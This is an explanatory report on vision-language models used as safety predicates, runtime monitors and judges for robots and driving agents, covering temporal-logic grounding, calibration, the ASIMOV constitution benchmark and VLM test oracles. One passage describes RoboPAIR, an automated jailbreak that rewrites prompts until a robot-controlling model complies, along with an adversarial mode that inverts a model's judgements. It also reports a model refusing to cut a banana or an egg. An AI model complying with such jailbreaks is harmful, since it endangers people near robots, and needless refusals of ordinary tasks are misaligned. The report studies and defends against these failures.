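# Vision-language models as judges and predicates in semantic safety specifications for robots and driving agents

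## What is a semantic safety property, and why ask a vision-language model whether it holds?

A semantic safety property is a safety condition that depends on what things are and what is happening, not only on distances, speeds or forces. "Stay at least 0.5 m from any obstacle" is a geometric condition, which a robot can check by measuring the distance with a laser scanner. No rangefinder can check a semantic condition such as "Do not serve peanuts to a person with a nut allergy." The peanut example comes from *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), which uses "semantic safety" for the many common-sense constraints of everyday places that nobody can list exhaustively. Its other examples include a soft toy on a hot stove and a knife pointing at a person.

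Engineers have long enforced geometric conditions with safety filters, which check each motion command and change it as little as possible when it would lead to danger. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* that these filters can come with mathematical guarantees but assume that somebody has already written the constraint in the robot's coordinates. In homes and hospitals, that is often impossible. In *From Words to Safety*, Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025) give the example of a nurse who tells a delivery robot to be quiet around a patient's bed. A condition can also be partly geometric and partly semantic, as in their example "Keep 0.25 m away from cars", which gives an exact distance but still requires the robot to know which objects are cars.

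This report uses two examples throughout. In the first, a robot arm must not carry an open container of liquid above electronics. Brunke and colleagues demonstrated a filter that stops an arm from moving a cup of water over a laptop but lets it move a dry sponge over the same laptop. The arm's path can be identical in both cases, and the space above the laptop is empty, so a collision checker would detect no collision. In the second example, a car must not proceed while a pedestrian is about to cross. A pedestrian standing at the kerb may be waiting for a gap in the traffic or for a taxi. The car should wait only in the first case, but the pedestrian's position can be the same in both.

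### Specifications, predicates and monitors

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. Its basic terms are predicates, functions that return true or false for a given state or image, such as "the arm is carrying open liquid" or "the gripper is above electronics". Temporal logic is a formal language that joins predicates with "and", "or" and "not" and adds operators over time, chiefly "always" and "eventually". Many safety rules have the form "always not p", where p is the dangerous condition:

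- always not (carrying open liquid and above electronics)
- always not (pedestrian about to cross and car proceeding)

An arm that never moves satisfies the first formula, so designers usually add an "eventually" condition, for example that the cup eventually reaches the table.

Once every predicate has a value at every moment of a run, checking the formula is mechanical. The logic defines "always" and "not", but it doesn't define terms like "electronics" and "about to cross".

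Engineers can check a specification against a model of the system before deployment, or they can use a runtime monitor, a component that checks a condition while the system runs and can trigger a stop or a fallback. Feng and colleagues describe vision-language models as "open-world" runtime monitors because a user can state a new condition in ordinary words while the robot is running. Their filter simulates possible trajectories at every control step and overrides the planned command when the predicted safety margin becomes too small.

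### Models that score and models that answer

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text together and returns either a similarity score or a written answer. The best-known scoring model is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. As *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) explains, one encoder in such a model turns an image into a vector, a long list of numbers, and a second encoder turns a text into a vector in the same space. Training on pairs of images and captions brings the two vectors of each pair as close together as possible. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (same direction). A user can classify a picture without labelled training pictures of each class by writing one caption per class, such as "An image of a truck",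 and taking the caption with the highest score.

A developer must set a threshold or a comparison to turn a similarity score, such as 0.3 between a camera frame and the words "an open cup above a laptop", into a predicate that is true or false. Mangal and colleagues use a comparison in which an image contains a concept if it scores higher for that concept than for every other concept on a list. The result therefore depends partly on the other concepts the developer puts on the list, which in practice are irrelevant to the image.

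Models of the second kind write their answer. Sermanet and colleagues show Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, a kitchen scene with the context that it is a robot chef, an instruction to leave the kitchen with the stove on, and a set of written rules. Asked whether the instruction breaks the rules, the model returns "True", a reason, a proposed correction and the number of the broken rule. Such a model can also consider circumstances that no image shows. In one of their examples, an instruction to pick up a chainsaw and cut the leg off a table may be fine for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the same table. The written reason is convenient for a human reader, but it comes from the same model, so somebody still has to check it against the scene.

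### Requirements about the world

Software engineers encountered the gap between formal terms and physical things long before vision-language models existed. Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave developed an account of this gap in the 1990s. Zave recalls that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood such basic issues better. Their fullest joint statement is the 1997 paper "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) sets out the same view.

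Jackson separates the machine, meaning the computer and its program, from the environment, the part of the world in which people will notice the machine's effects. A requirement is a condition on the environment. The machine can only touch the environment through what the two share, such as a sensor reading or a motor switch. A specification in Jackson's narrow sense is a condition on those shared things alone. Something has to connect the two, and he writes the connection as

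E, S ⊢ R

which means that the requirement R follows logically from the specification S together with E, a set of assertions about how the environment behaves whatever the machine does. E is what other writers call the domain assumptions.

His example is a lift that is required to stop with its car level with the floor. The machine controlling the lift cannot observe the car's position directly, because it is connected to the lift only through a motor switch and a floor sensor. The sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car coasts 8 inches after the motor stops. A program specified to cut the motor when the sensor comes on will therefore stop the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. If the brakes wear and the car coasts 12 inches, the program still satisfies its specification, but the car stops 3.75 inches above the floor and passengers can trip on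 the step.

The assertions in E are about real things, so each basic term in them needs a designation, which pairs a formal term with an informal rule for recognising the thing in the world. Jackson shows how much care this takes with the predicate Mother(x, y). "x is the mother of y" leaves stepmothers and adoptive mothers unclear. "Natural mother" fails for surrogacy. "Genetic mother" is good enough for most purposes. Some everyday words are unsuitable as basic terms, such as "flight" in an airline system, because it is unclear whether a cancelled flight is a flight, or whether two planes can fly one flight between them. Jackson instead defines a "trip" from take-offs and landings, which people can recognise reliably.

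No recognition rule is perfect, so, as Jackson points out, a claim that a system meets its requirements cannot be more accurate than the rules that tie its terms to the world. He cites the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, to which a panel indicator contributed by showing a valve as shut when it was open. The indicator showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve. Nobody had specified what "valve shut" referred to, and the indicator relied on a quantity that was easy to measure instead.

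### Why "about to cross" has no rule in pixels

Jackson requires that a specification reduce to statements the machine can evaluate for itself. A safety specification takes the form "whenever c is true do not permit e to occur", where c depends only on the history of what the machine and its environment share. For the car, e is moving forward, and c must be a function of camera pixels, other sensor readings and the car's own speed. The pedestrian's intention is not one of these inputs. In a close parallel from Jackson, a customer wants a lift to cancel a floor request when the passenger who made it gets out early. The rule is easy to write formally, but no program can guarantee it in an ordinary lift, because the buttons and sensors do not identify individual passengers.

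The pedestrian's case is less hopeless, because people do recognise someone who is about to cross by a glance at the traffic, a shift of weight or a foot over the kerb. But they cannot write that recognition down as a condition on pixel values. The same posture produces different pixel values when the light, clothing or camera angle changes, and it means something else at a bus stop. Mangal and colleagues name the low-level nature of pixels as one reason why formal specifications for vision systems are hard to express. Roboticists raised a similar objection in 2009, which Sermanet and colleagues quote. Asked about building Asimov's laws into robots, they said the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?"

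Developers have had two ways round the difficulty. One is to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the condition. This is the same substitution as at Three Mile Island, except that here the designer makes it knowingly. For example, a rule might treat a pedestrian as about to cross when they are within a metre of the kerb and moving towards the road. The rule is exact and easy to check, but it also stops the car for people walking up to a bus stop and misses a child who starts running from three metres back.

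The other way is to train a classifier on hand-labelled examples. People mark thousands of images as "about to cross" or "not about to cross", and a network learns to reproduce the labels. This can work well for one important condition that never changes, but every new term needs new labels. Mangal and colleagues mention the same drawback in earlier methods for finding human concepts inside a vision network. For household robots, the list of terms is open-ended. Brunke and colleagues call such constraints tedious to specify by hand because they change with the object in the gripper and the scene around it.

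The main practical reason to ask a vision-language model is that it removes most of that work, because the developer supplies the term in words and needs no new dataset. But the model does not supply a designation in Jackson's sense. "About to cross" holds when the model outputs "yes", and nobody has written a rule that a second person could apply to the street to compare answers.

### Intended meaning, model verdict and the grounding assumption

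For a scene x, the intended meaning, h(x), is the verdict that competent, properly informed people would give. The model predicate, g(x), is the verdict that the vision-language model outputs for x. In both cases, a verdict of "true" means that the dangerous condition holds. The grounding assumption is that g(x) agrees with h(x) on the scenes the system will meet.

Put into Jackson's scheme, the car's case looks like this:

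- R: whenever h(x) is true, the car does not proceed.
- S: whenever g(x) is true, the car does not proceed.
- E: whenever h(x) is true, g(x) is true.

R follows directly from E and S, but proving S without E does not establish R. E is the only half of the grounding assumption that safety needs. When E fails, the model classifies an unsafe scene as safe, which is a miss. The converse half, that g(x) is true only when h(x) is, prevents needless stops, such as braking for every person on the pavement, which would make a car impractical to keep in service.

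The two verdicts can differ for several reasons. The model may misread a clear picture, or the picture may lack the fact that matters. For example, a camera at table height does not show whether an opaque mug is full, though an informed person knows. A different sensor might help in that case, but a better model would not. Sometimes h(x) itself is unsettled. Sermanet and colleagues accept that people disagree about which actions are undesirable, and they label their test scenes by human vote.

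Simulation hides much of this. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), one version of a robot-arm filter receives exact object positions from the simulator and a coded form of the constraint, while the other receives camera views and the constraint in words. The experiments can compare the two because the simulator records where every block is. A kitchen has no such record, so people have to look at scenes to judge agreement with h(x). Mangal and colleagues treat a match between concept scores and human understanding as an ideal, and they test for it statistically.

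The words "on the scenes the system will meet" also matter. Jackson asks that a recognition rule be good enough for the world throughout the system's working life, and he warns that installing a system changes its environment, with traffic and human habits as notorious examples. If pedestrians learn that a certain make of car always yields, some will step out later and with less warning, and a model that was accurate on last year's streets will face different scenes.

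### Where a model can enter

A vision-language model can supply a single term in a formula. It computes "about to cross" from the current image, ordinary instruments measure whether the car is moving, and temporal logic combines the two over time. Mangal and colleagues use such terms in specifications that they then check by proof. The grounding assumption here concerns only one phrase, which engineers can test by itself.

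A model can also judge a whole rule. It receives "do not carry liquid over electronics" in plain language, together with a scene, plan or video, and returns a verdict, as Gemini does with the written "constitution" in the stove example. Because the rule isn't translated into a formula, the grounding assumption has to cover everything in the sentence, including "not" and "over", which a logic would have handled exactly.

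Alternatively, a model can write the constraint and conventional software can enforce it. Brunke and colleagues give a language model the name of the object in the gripper and the labels of the objects in the scene. For a cup of water and a laptop, the model outputs that the cup must not be above the laptop, that the arm should approach with caution, and that it should not rotate the cup freely. The software then extends the laptop's measured shape upwards beyond the robot's reach, fits a smooth surface around it, and keeps the gripper outside. Feng and colleagues have a language model fill in a template with fields for the constraint type, the object, a buffer distance and two speed limits. The template has no field for noise, so the model turns "be quiet around the bed" into limits on distance and speed, which a slow robot can meet even if its wheel squeaks.

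A person can check an author's list of constraints for mistakes before the robot moves. If the list omits the laptop, the filter will enforce the remaining constraints and let the cup pass over the laptop. Even a correct list can fail if an object is mislabeled. Brunke and colleagues use CLIP to label clusters of measured points, and if CLIP gives the laptop's cluster the wrong label, the filter won't apply the rule about laptops to it.

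## How does a model's answer about one image enter a temporal-logic formula?

A vision-language model takes one image or a short run of images, but a rule that begins with "always" covers a whole drive. To use the model as a predicate, engineers need a procedure that turns many uncertain scores into one verdict on the formula. Yang, Gaglione and colleagues (2023) described such a procedure in *Specification-Driven Video Search via Foundation Models and Formal Verification*, and several later systems build on it. They designed it to search video collections. A user types a rule such as "never show faces", and the program returns the clips that satisfy it. A safety engineer has to do the same calculation to check recorded drives against a traffic rule.

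### From a rule to a formula

The program first asks GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to extract the noun phrases from the rule. Each phrase becomes an atomic proposition, a predicate with no smaller parts. GPT-4 then rewrites the rule as a formula over these propositions, in a version of temporal logic for sequences that end, as videos do. For a set of driving recordings, Yang and colleagues supplied six propositions (pedestrian, stop sign, red light, green light, accelerate and brake) and three rules in English. GPT-4 returned the following formulas, in which the arrow means "if ... then":

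- "Yield to pedestrians": always (pedestrian → brake)
- "Slow down after seeing the stop sign or red light": always ((stop sign or red light) → next brake)
- "Accelerate sometime after the light turns from red to green": always ((red light and next green light) → next eventually accelerate)

Translating the rule into a formula already changes its meaning. The formula for yielding requires the car to brake whenever a pedestrian is visible, even one walking along the far pavement. "Next" refers to the next sampled frame, so in these recordings, which are sampled once per second, "next brake" means braking one second later. At ten frames per second, the same formula would require braking a tenth of a second later.

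A formula can also be wrong in ways that are harder to notice. *RT-NeuS* (2026), a successor that answers questions about videos, gives the example of a man who finds tree branches, strips their bark and uses them. Its formula is "(eventually finds and eventually strips) until uses". Under the standard meaning of "until", that formula is true if the man is using branches in the opening frame, even if he never found or stripped any. A better vision model would not fix this error in the logic.

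### From a score to a probability

For each proposition and each frame, the program runs Grounded-SAM, a model that finds objects matching a phrase and attaches a confidence score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.6 does not mean that the detection is right 60% of the time. To find out what it does mean, Yang and colleagues ran the model on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and grouped the detections by score. In each group they divided the number of correct detections by the total number of detections. They then fitted a curve through the results:

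M(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−50(x − 0.56)))

Here x is the raw score and M(x) is the estimated chance that the detection is correct. M(x) rises very steeply, from 0.12 at a raw score of 0.52 to 0.50 at 0.56 and 0.88 at 0.60. On ImageNet, every detection above 0.64 was correct and every detection below 0.38 was wrong, so the program rounds the probability to 1 above 0.64 and to 0 below 0.38.

Using this curve on other footage assumes, as the paper states, that the model performs as consistently on new data as on the validation set. ImageNet photographs mostly show one prominent object, whereas a pedestrian in a dashboard camera's picture at dusk may be a few dozen pixels high. The curve is so steep that if driving footage lowered all scores by 0.04, a detection that should have a probability of 0.88 would receive 0.50.

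The program also uses 1 − M(x) as the probability that an object is absent, but the validation measures only how many detections are correct, not how many objects the model missed. If a real pedestrian gets a score of 0.35, the formula receives a probability of 1 that no pedestrian is there.

### From frames to an automaton

The program next builds a probabilistic automaton, a set of states joined by transitions that each have a probability. Every frame contributes one state for each combination of truth values, so the two propositions "pedestrian crossing" and "car moving" give a frame four states. With n propositions a frame has 2^n states, so ten frames and six propositions produce 640. Rounding scores to 0 or 1 keeps the number manageable because the program deletes every state with probability zero.

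The probability of a state is the product of the probabilities of its terms, using 1 − p for a false term whose probability of being true is p. If "pedestrian crossing" has probability 0.1 and "car moving" has 0.9, the state in which both are true has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The program adds a transition with that probability from every state of the previous frame to the new state.

Each path through the automaton is one possible account of what happened in the clip. The model checker Storm adds up the probabilities of all the paths on which the formula is true, and the program accepts the clip if the total exceeds 0.5. For "never show faces", only the path with no face in any frame counts. One college's introductory video satisfied that rule with probability 0.7%, and two others satisfied it with probabilities of 100% and 0%. A driving recording satisfied the three traffic rules above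 with probabilities of 100%, 73% and 100%. In that test, people had labelled acceleration and braking by hand, so the model labelled only the pedestrians, signs and lights.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on two larger datasets with human annotations. On HMDB-51, a set of short clips of people, they checked privacy rules such as never revealing gender. About 90% of the clips the program returned were correct (precision), and it returned over 80% of the clips it should have (recall). On nuScenes, a dataset of city driving, precision was about 95% and recall was again above 80%.

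Most clips received a probability close to 0 or 1, and accuracy on those clips exceeded 95%. Around 0.5, accuracy fell below 40% on the privacy videos and below 50% on the driving videos. A well-calibrated 0.5 should be right about half the time, so probabilities near 0.5 are weak evidence either way. The method also handles only static descriptions, so it can look for a pedestrian but not for one who is about to cross.

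### What NSVS-TL and NeuS-V changed

Choi, Goel and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to long videos in *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Video Understanding* and called the result NSVS-TL. They fitted a separate curve for each detector and chose the two cut-offs empirically. They also added a filter that admits a frame to the automaton only if the detector finds relevant content in it and the frame passes a check against the formula. The program extends the automaton frame by frame, and when the formula is satisfied, it saves the scene and starts again.

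Filtering works for finding matching scenes, but it can hide violations of a safety rule. "Always" covers only the frames the filter kept, so a frame in which the detector missed the pedestrian may never enter the calculation. *NeuS-QA* (2025), which answers questions about long videos, rechecks the formula after each new frame and excludes the frame if the formula no longer holds, whereas a safety monitor would have to report that frame.

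To test NSVS-TL, Choi and colleagues stitched photographs into artificial videos and annotated real driving footage from nuScenes and Waymo. They compared several detectors while keeping the logic the same. The table gives F1 scores for the driving footage. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, with 1 being perfect.

| Detector | Waymo: A until B | Waymo: (A and B) until C | nuScenes: A until B | nuScenes: (A and B) until C |
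|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n (small) | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| YOLOv8m (medium) | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| YOLOv8x (large) | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.52 |

The formula is the same in every row, so the difference between 0.20 and 0.83 comes entirely from the detector. The logic also helps. It scored 9–15% higher in F1 than GPT-4 did when given the list of detections and asked which frames satisfied the rule. GPT-4's performance dropped sharply on videos longer than 1,000 seconds, while the logic remained steady up to 2,400 seconds. These comparisons used language models that are now old, but the temporal operators are already exact, so they don't need to improve as models do.

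*Neuro-Symbolic Evaluation of Text-to-Video Models using Formal Verification* (Sharan, Choi and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the automaton to score how well a generated video follows its prompt. Its system, NeuS-V, replaces the object detector with InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model that writes answers. NeuS-V prompts the model to say whether a proposition is present, allows only "Yes" or "No", and uses the probability of the answer word as the proposition's score. Each question covers three frames, so a proposition can describe a short movement such as "cyclist turns". NSVS-TL could not do this reliably. It could find a man on a horse but had difficulty with a man falling from one.

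For calibration, Sharan and colleagues used 40,000 image-caption pairs from COCO, a set of captioned photographs. They made the false pairs by giving images a random caption from another image, and chose the threshold that classified the most pairs correctly. This test is easy because a random caption usually describes something quite different, whereas a safety predicate has to distinguish similar scenes, such as a pedestrian waiting to cross and one waiting for a taxi. The calibration images are also single photographs, although the system later queries three frames at once. A threshold that maximises accuracy also weights misses and false alarms equally, which few safety engineers would want.

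NeuS-V's final score is an average rank, not a probability. For each of four formulas, which cover objects, positions, actions and the whole prompt, the system ranks a video's satisfaction probability among those of many generated videos, then averages the four ranks. Across four video generators, the scores' correlation with human ratings was between 0.48 and 0.62. With one frame per question, it fell to between 0.29 and 0.51. Replacing InternVL2 with Llama 3.2 in the single-frame version reduced it further, to between −0.02 and 0.16, because Llama's answers were overconfident and calibration did not correct them. A correlation of about 0.5 may be enough to compare video generators over many prompts, but it is weak support for a verdict on a single video. *We'll Fix it in Post* (2025) nevertheless uses the same kind of satisfaction probability as feedback to improve individual generated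 videos.

### Ten frames at a crossing

*LogSTOP* (2025) states the general problem behind these systems, which is how to score a temporal formula given a score for each basic property at each moment. The formula's score depends on how the frames relate to one another.

Suppose the rule "always not (pedestrian crossing and car moving)" is applied to a clip of ten frames. In every frame, the calibrated probability is 0.1 that a pedestrian is crossing and 0.9 that the car is moving. On Yang's curve, these correspond to raw scores of about 0.52 and 0.60, so neither would be rounded to 0 or 1. If the two conditions are independent within a frame, the probability of a violation in each frame is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If the frames are also independent, the probability that the rule holds throughout the clip is (1 − 0.09)^10, or about 0.39.

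Now suppose that the frame verdicts are fully correlated, for example because the doubtful shape by the kerb is a crossing pedestrian in all ten frames or in none. The probability that the rule holds is then 0.91. With a cut-off of 0.5, the program accepts the clip, whereas it rejects the clip with the same scores if the frames are treated as independent.

Real clips lie somewhere between these extremes. If r is the correlation between violations in neighbouring frames, and each frame depends only on the one before, the probability for n frames is 0.91 × (0.91 + 0.09r)^(n−1):

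| Correlation between neighbouring frames (r) | 10 frames | 20 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| 1 (stand or fall together) | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so high correlations are more realistic than low ones. Someone who is crossing now will usually still be crossing a moment later. The model's mistakes also persist, because whatever made it misread a dark coat in one frame is still there in the next. If the frames are treated as independent, sampling the same clip twice as often cuts the probability from 0.39 to 0.15, even though the clip shows the same events.

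The formulas in all three early papers assume that each state is independent of the previous one. Yang and colleagues and Choi and colleagues give a transition into a given state the same probability whichever state it comes from. Sharan and colleagues describe the video as a Markov chain, in which the next state may depend on the current one. Such a model could represent that a pedestrian who is crossing in one frame is likely to still be crossing in the next, but their transition formula contains only the scores of the new frames.

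They also multiply terms within a frame as if they were independent. In their own example, "cyclist turns" has probability 0.8, "cyclist avoids obstacle" has 0.9, and the joint state gets 0.72, although the cyclist turns in order to avoid the obstacle. The error is small because those two values limit the joint probability to between 0.7 and 0.8. The assumption matters more at the crossing, where the probability that a pedestrian is crossing while the car is moving could be anything from 0, if the car always stops for pedestrians, to 0.1. Over ten frames, without assuming independence within or between frames, the probability that the rule holds could be anything from 0 to 1 given the same scores.

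For an "always not" rule, treating positively correlated frames as independent is cautious, because it overestimates the chance of a violation. For an "eventually" rule, the same assumption overestimates the chance that the rule is satisfied. If each of ten frames has a 0.09 chance of showing the car braking, independence gives a 0.61 chance that the car eventually brakes. If the frames are perfectly correlated, the chance is only 0.09. A rule that requires the car to brake at some point could therefore pass even if all ten scores are low.

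Rounding scores to 0 or 1 masks much of this effect in ordinary clips, because few uncertain values remain to multiply. The effect is largest in clips where several frames have uncertain scores, for example when a parked van partly hides a pedestrian.

### What "not" and "and" do to errors

Negation turns a detector's missed detections into false positives and its false detections into false negatives. If the detector misses a face, "no face" is wrongly counted as true, and a video that should fail "never show faces" passes. If it reports a face that isn't there, a harmless video fails. Raising the detection threshold to avoid false positives therefore makes every negated term in the formula less reliable. The problem is especially severe in NSVS-TL, which sets any score below its false-positive threshold to zero, so the negated term counts as certain.

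When a formula joins the parts of a dangerous condition by conjunction, misses become more common. Suppose that a model recognises 90% of crossing pedestrians and 90% of moving cars, with independent errors. It recognises both in only 81% of the frames where both are present, and with four such terms the figure falls to 66%. False alarms become rarer. If two terms are each falsely reported 10% of the time, both are falsely reported together only 1% of the time. This is a bad trade-off for a safety rule, but the designer can avoid most of it by taking the car's motion from a wheel sensor, which leaves only the pedestrian term in doubt.

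In NSVS-TL's tests on artificial videos, the effect of combining two events in a formula depended on the detector. With CLIP, the F1 score was 0.68 for finding a single event that always holds, but only 0.12 for finding two events together. With the largest YOLO model, the F1 score was 0.77 for the single event and 0.85 for the two together. A likely reason is that CLIP gives the whole image one score per caption while YOLO locates each object separately, though the two tasks also used partly different images.

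Rules of the form "if p then q" are true whenever p is false. In "always (pedestrian → brake)", the condition inside "always" therefore holds in every frame without a detected pedestrian. A car with a covered camera would detect no pedestrians and so satisfy the rule even if it never braked.

Checking more frames with the same model gives little protection against a mistake that the model repeats. Suppose a monitor has to recognise a pedestrian in only one of ten frames, and the model misses pedestrians in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the model misses the same person in all ten frames about once in ten billion cases. If the misses have a common cause, such as dark clothing at night, this can happen in one case out of ten.

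### Margins instead of probabilities

Several systems from 2026 use signal temporal logic, which works with measured quantities such as distance and speed. In addition to a true-or-false result, it gives a formula a robustness value, the margin by which a trajectory satisfies or breaks it. If a robot must always stay 1 m from obstacles and its closest approach is 0.8 m, the robustness is −0.2 m. Negation flips the sign. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest margin over time, and "eventually" takes the largest.

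Errors don't compound under these rules as they do under multiplication. If every basic margin is accurate to within 5 cm, the margin of the whole formula is also accurate to within 5 cm, however many frames there are. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) relies on this property to monitor many formulas with one set of predicted margins, to which it adds a statistical error bound. But the property only helps when errors are bounded. If a model mistakes a pedestrian for a signpost, it leaves the pedestrian out of the formula, and a bound on distance errors doesn't cover that mistake.

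*From Language to Logic* (Sakano, Harrington and Xu, 2026) uses a vision model to ground the terms in its safety rules. People translate the rules into signal temporal logic by hand, and the proposal assumes that they do so correctly. This can easily go wrong, as it does in the paper itself, where the table of rules requires a drone to leave the space above a sidewalk within five seconds, but parts of the text apply the rule to grass. A segmentation model then gives each pixel a probability for labels such as tree, water or grass. The system multiplies each probability by the penalty for flying there and adds up the results to make a map for the planner.

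Averaging costs in this way weakens a hard rule. If trees cost 100 and grass costs 1, a pixel that the model labels as 10% tree and 90% grass costs 10.9. A real tree that the model labels mostly as grass therefore gets a low cost. Sakano and colleagues present the design as a theoretical architecture and report no experiments.

In *STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model writes the formula using only terms from a fixed library. Ordinary code computes terms such as "grasped" or "placed" from the positions of objects and the robot. On 49 simulated tasks with added constraints, such as deadlines and areas to avoid, the system completed 80% without breaking a constraint, compared with 14% for SmolVLA, a learned model that turns images and instructions directly into movements. The system broke a constraint in 20% of runs, compared with 53% for SmolVLA.

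Those figures mainly measure translation and control, because the program read the objects' identities and positions from the simulator. On a real robot arm, a vision-language model labelled the objects and a depth camera located them. The system still outperformed a version without temporal logic in all four kinds of task, by up to 45 percentage points. The grounding assumption now covers the labels and positions that the library's code receives.

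Other successors use different kinds of predicate. *FVScore* (2026) sends some propositions to specialised tools for depth order, type of shot, movement or sound, and requires an "always" proposition to hold in every frame. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) defines predicates directly on embeddings, the vectors a vision model computes from images, and sets their thresholds from data.

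A fixed library like the one in *STeP* makes each term easier to test, but a user cannot add a term such as "about to cross" just by typing it.

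## How do models apply a whole safety rule written in plain language?

When a model applies a whole sentence, a user can add a rule such as "do not carry liquid over electronics" by typing it, and nobody has to split the rule into terms or program each one. In some systems the model judges whether the rule is broken, while in others it drafts a constraint that a conventional algorithm enforces. Engineers can prove theorems about the enforcement, but those theorems do not show that the model's constraint matches the user's rule.

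### Robot constitutions

Sermanet and colleagues call a list of plain-language rules a constitution. The robot's software applies it by putting the text before the question it sends to the model. Writing the rules is harder, and they generate them from everyday scenes rather than from a few abstract laws.

The process begins with an ordinary video frame from a home or office. Gemini 1.5 Pro proposes a dangerous addition, such as a small child next to the robot, and Google's image generator Imagen 3 draws it in. Gemini then writes several contexts for the new picture, with good, neutral and bad instructions for each. It also writes rules that would prevent the bad ones. For a picture with a chainsaw added to a table, it wrote the rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

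This produces far more rules than anyone could use. The most successful way to shorten the list was to go through it in order, adding a rule to the constitution only if it was not already covered and raised no ethical conflict. Gemini can then amend each rule by looking for a situation in which following it would be wrong and writing an exception. For example, Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human, so a robot that followed it strictly might refuse to perform life-saving surgery. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm. This avoids the refusal, but the judge must now compare harms, which is harder than recognising an injury.

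Sermanet and colleagues built the ASIMOV benchmark to measure how well a constitution works. It contains pictures paired with instructions, written questions based on injury reports from American hospitals, and ethical dilemmas. They score models by alignment rate, the share of a model's verdicts that match the human label. They also ran every test in an "adversary" mode, prompting the model to swap good and bad but still obey its constitution. This simulates a compromised model and shows how much the written rules guide it by themselves.

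| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal mode | Adversary mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| "Good Person", two lines, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
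| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The top rate of 84.3% is an average of the two modes. In normal mode, the constitution that achieved it raised alignment by only about four percentage points, from 83.6% to 87.7%, and a two-line constitution did slightly better. Most of the gain comes from adversary mode, where, as Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge, the model without a constitution is at a disadvantage. It has to judge whether an instruction is undesirable, which is what the adversary prompt reverses, while the model with a constitution has to judge whether the instruction breaks the rules. They also compared 339 constitutions, so the best score is probably partly due to luck.

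Amending the rules does not always help. Five rounds of amendment raised the score for one set of 32 generated rules from 68.7% to 80.6%, but ten rounds lowered the score for Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%.

The alignment rate also gives limited evidence about the grounding assumption. Of the 2,273 instructions in the validation set, 803 have no picture, and many of the others can be judged from the wording alone. The researchers therefore collected a separate set of everyday scenes in which the answer depends on the picture. For example, "Place finger under this" may be harmless or dangerous depending on the object shown. That set has only 159 instructions. An alignment rate of 87.7% means that about one verdict in eight is wrong, but because the rate counts misses and false alarms equally, readers can't tell from it how many of those errors would let a robot do something dangerous.

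In a live demonstration over a video call, the model judged the instruction "use the tool that is on the left on whatever is on the board". With a knife as the tool, it gave a violation score of 0% when a banana was on the board and 92% when a hand was. In another call, it rejected cutting a banana, citing a rule about fragile items. It also rejected cutting an egg on the grounds that an egg is a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues treat this as a moral judgement on which people differ. In both cases the model identified the object correctly but applied "fragile" or "living" more broadly than most cooks would.

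They propose running the constitution check in a separate "safety brain" that inspects every command before it reaches the robot's body. They tested part of this idea on seven driving situations from RoboPAIR, an automated attack that rewrites a prompt until the language model controlling a robot complies. The checker received the camera images and a dangerous command that had got past the main model. Without a constitution, it caught five of the seven commands. It caught all seven when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning and warned the model not to believe claims that the scene was fictional. Seven cases are too few to establish reliability, since a checker that misses 20% of such commands would still catch all seven about one time in five.

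### Grading recordings of robots

A judge can also grade a robot after it has acted. In software testing, a test oracle is a procedure that decides whether a test run passed. For robots, the oracle is often a person who has to watch the video. *VISOR* (Saurabh, Valle and colleagues, 2026) replaces that person with a vision-language model, which receives the frames in order and the task instruction, and returns "Successful" or "Failure". If the robot succeeded, a second prompt has the model grade the quality of the work as high, medium or low according to written criteria.

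Researchers tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,032 simulated videos of robot arms, half of them successes and half failures, and repeated each experiment ten times. Gemini had higher recall, meaning that it recognised more of the successful runs. GPT had higher precision, so a larger share of the runs it passed had succeeded. Together, these results mean that GPT passed fewer failed runs, and passing a failed run is the error a safety tester would care most about.

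In a smaller trial, the four open-source models labeled every video a success. Because success was the positive class, they got perfect recall and an F1 score of 0.667, even though they detected no failures. An F1 score calculated this way can therefore overstate how well a model works as a safety judge.

Saurabh and colleagues also measured the two remaining models' uncertainty, hoping that testers could send doubtful cases to a person. The models were usually confident, and their uncertainty had little correlation with their errors. If people reviewed only the uncertain videos, they would therefore miss many of the models' mistakes.

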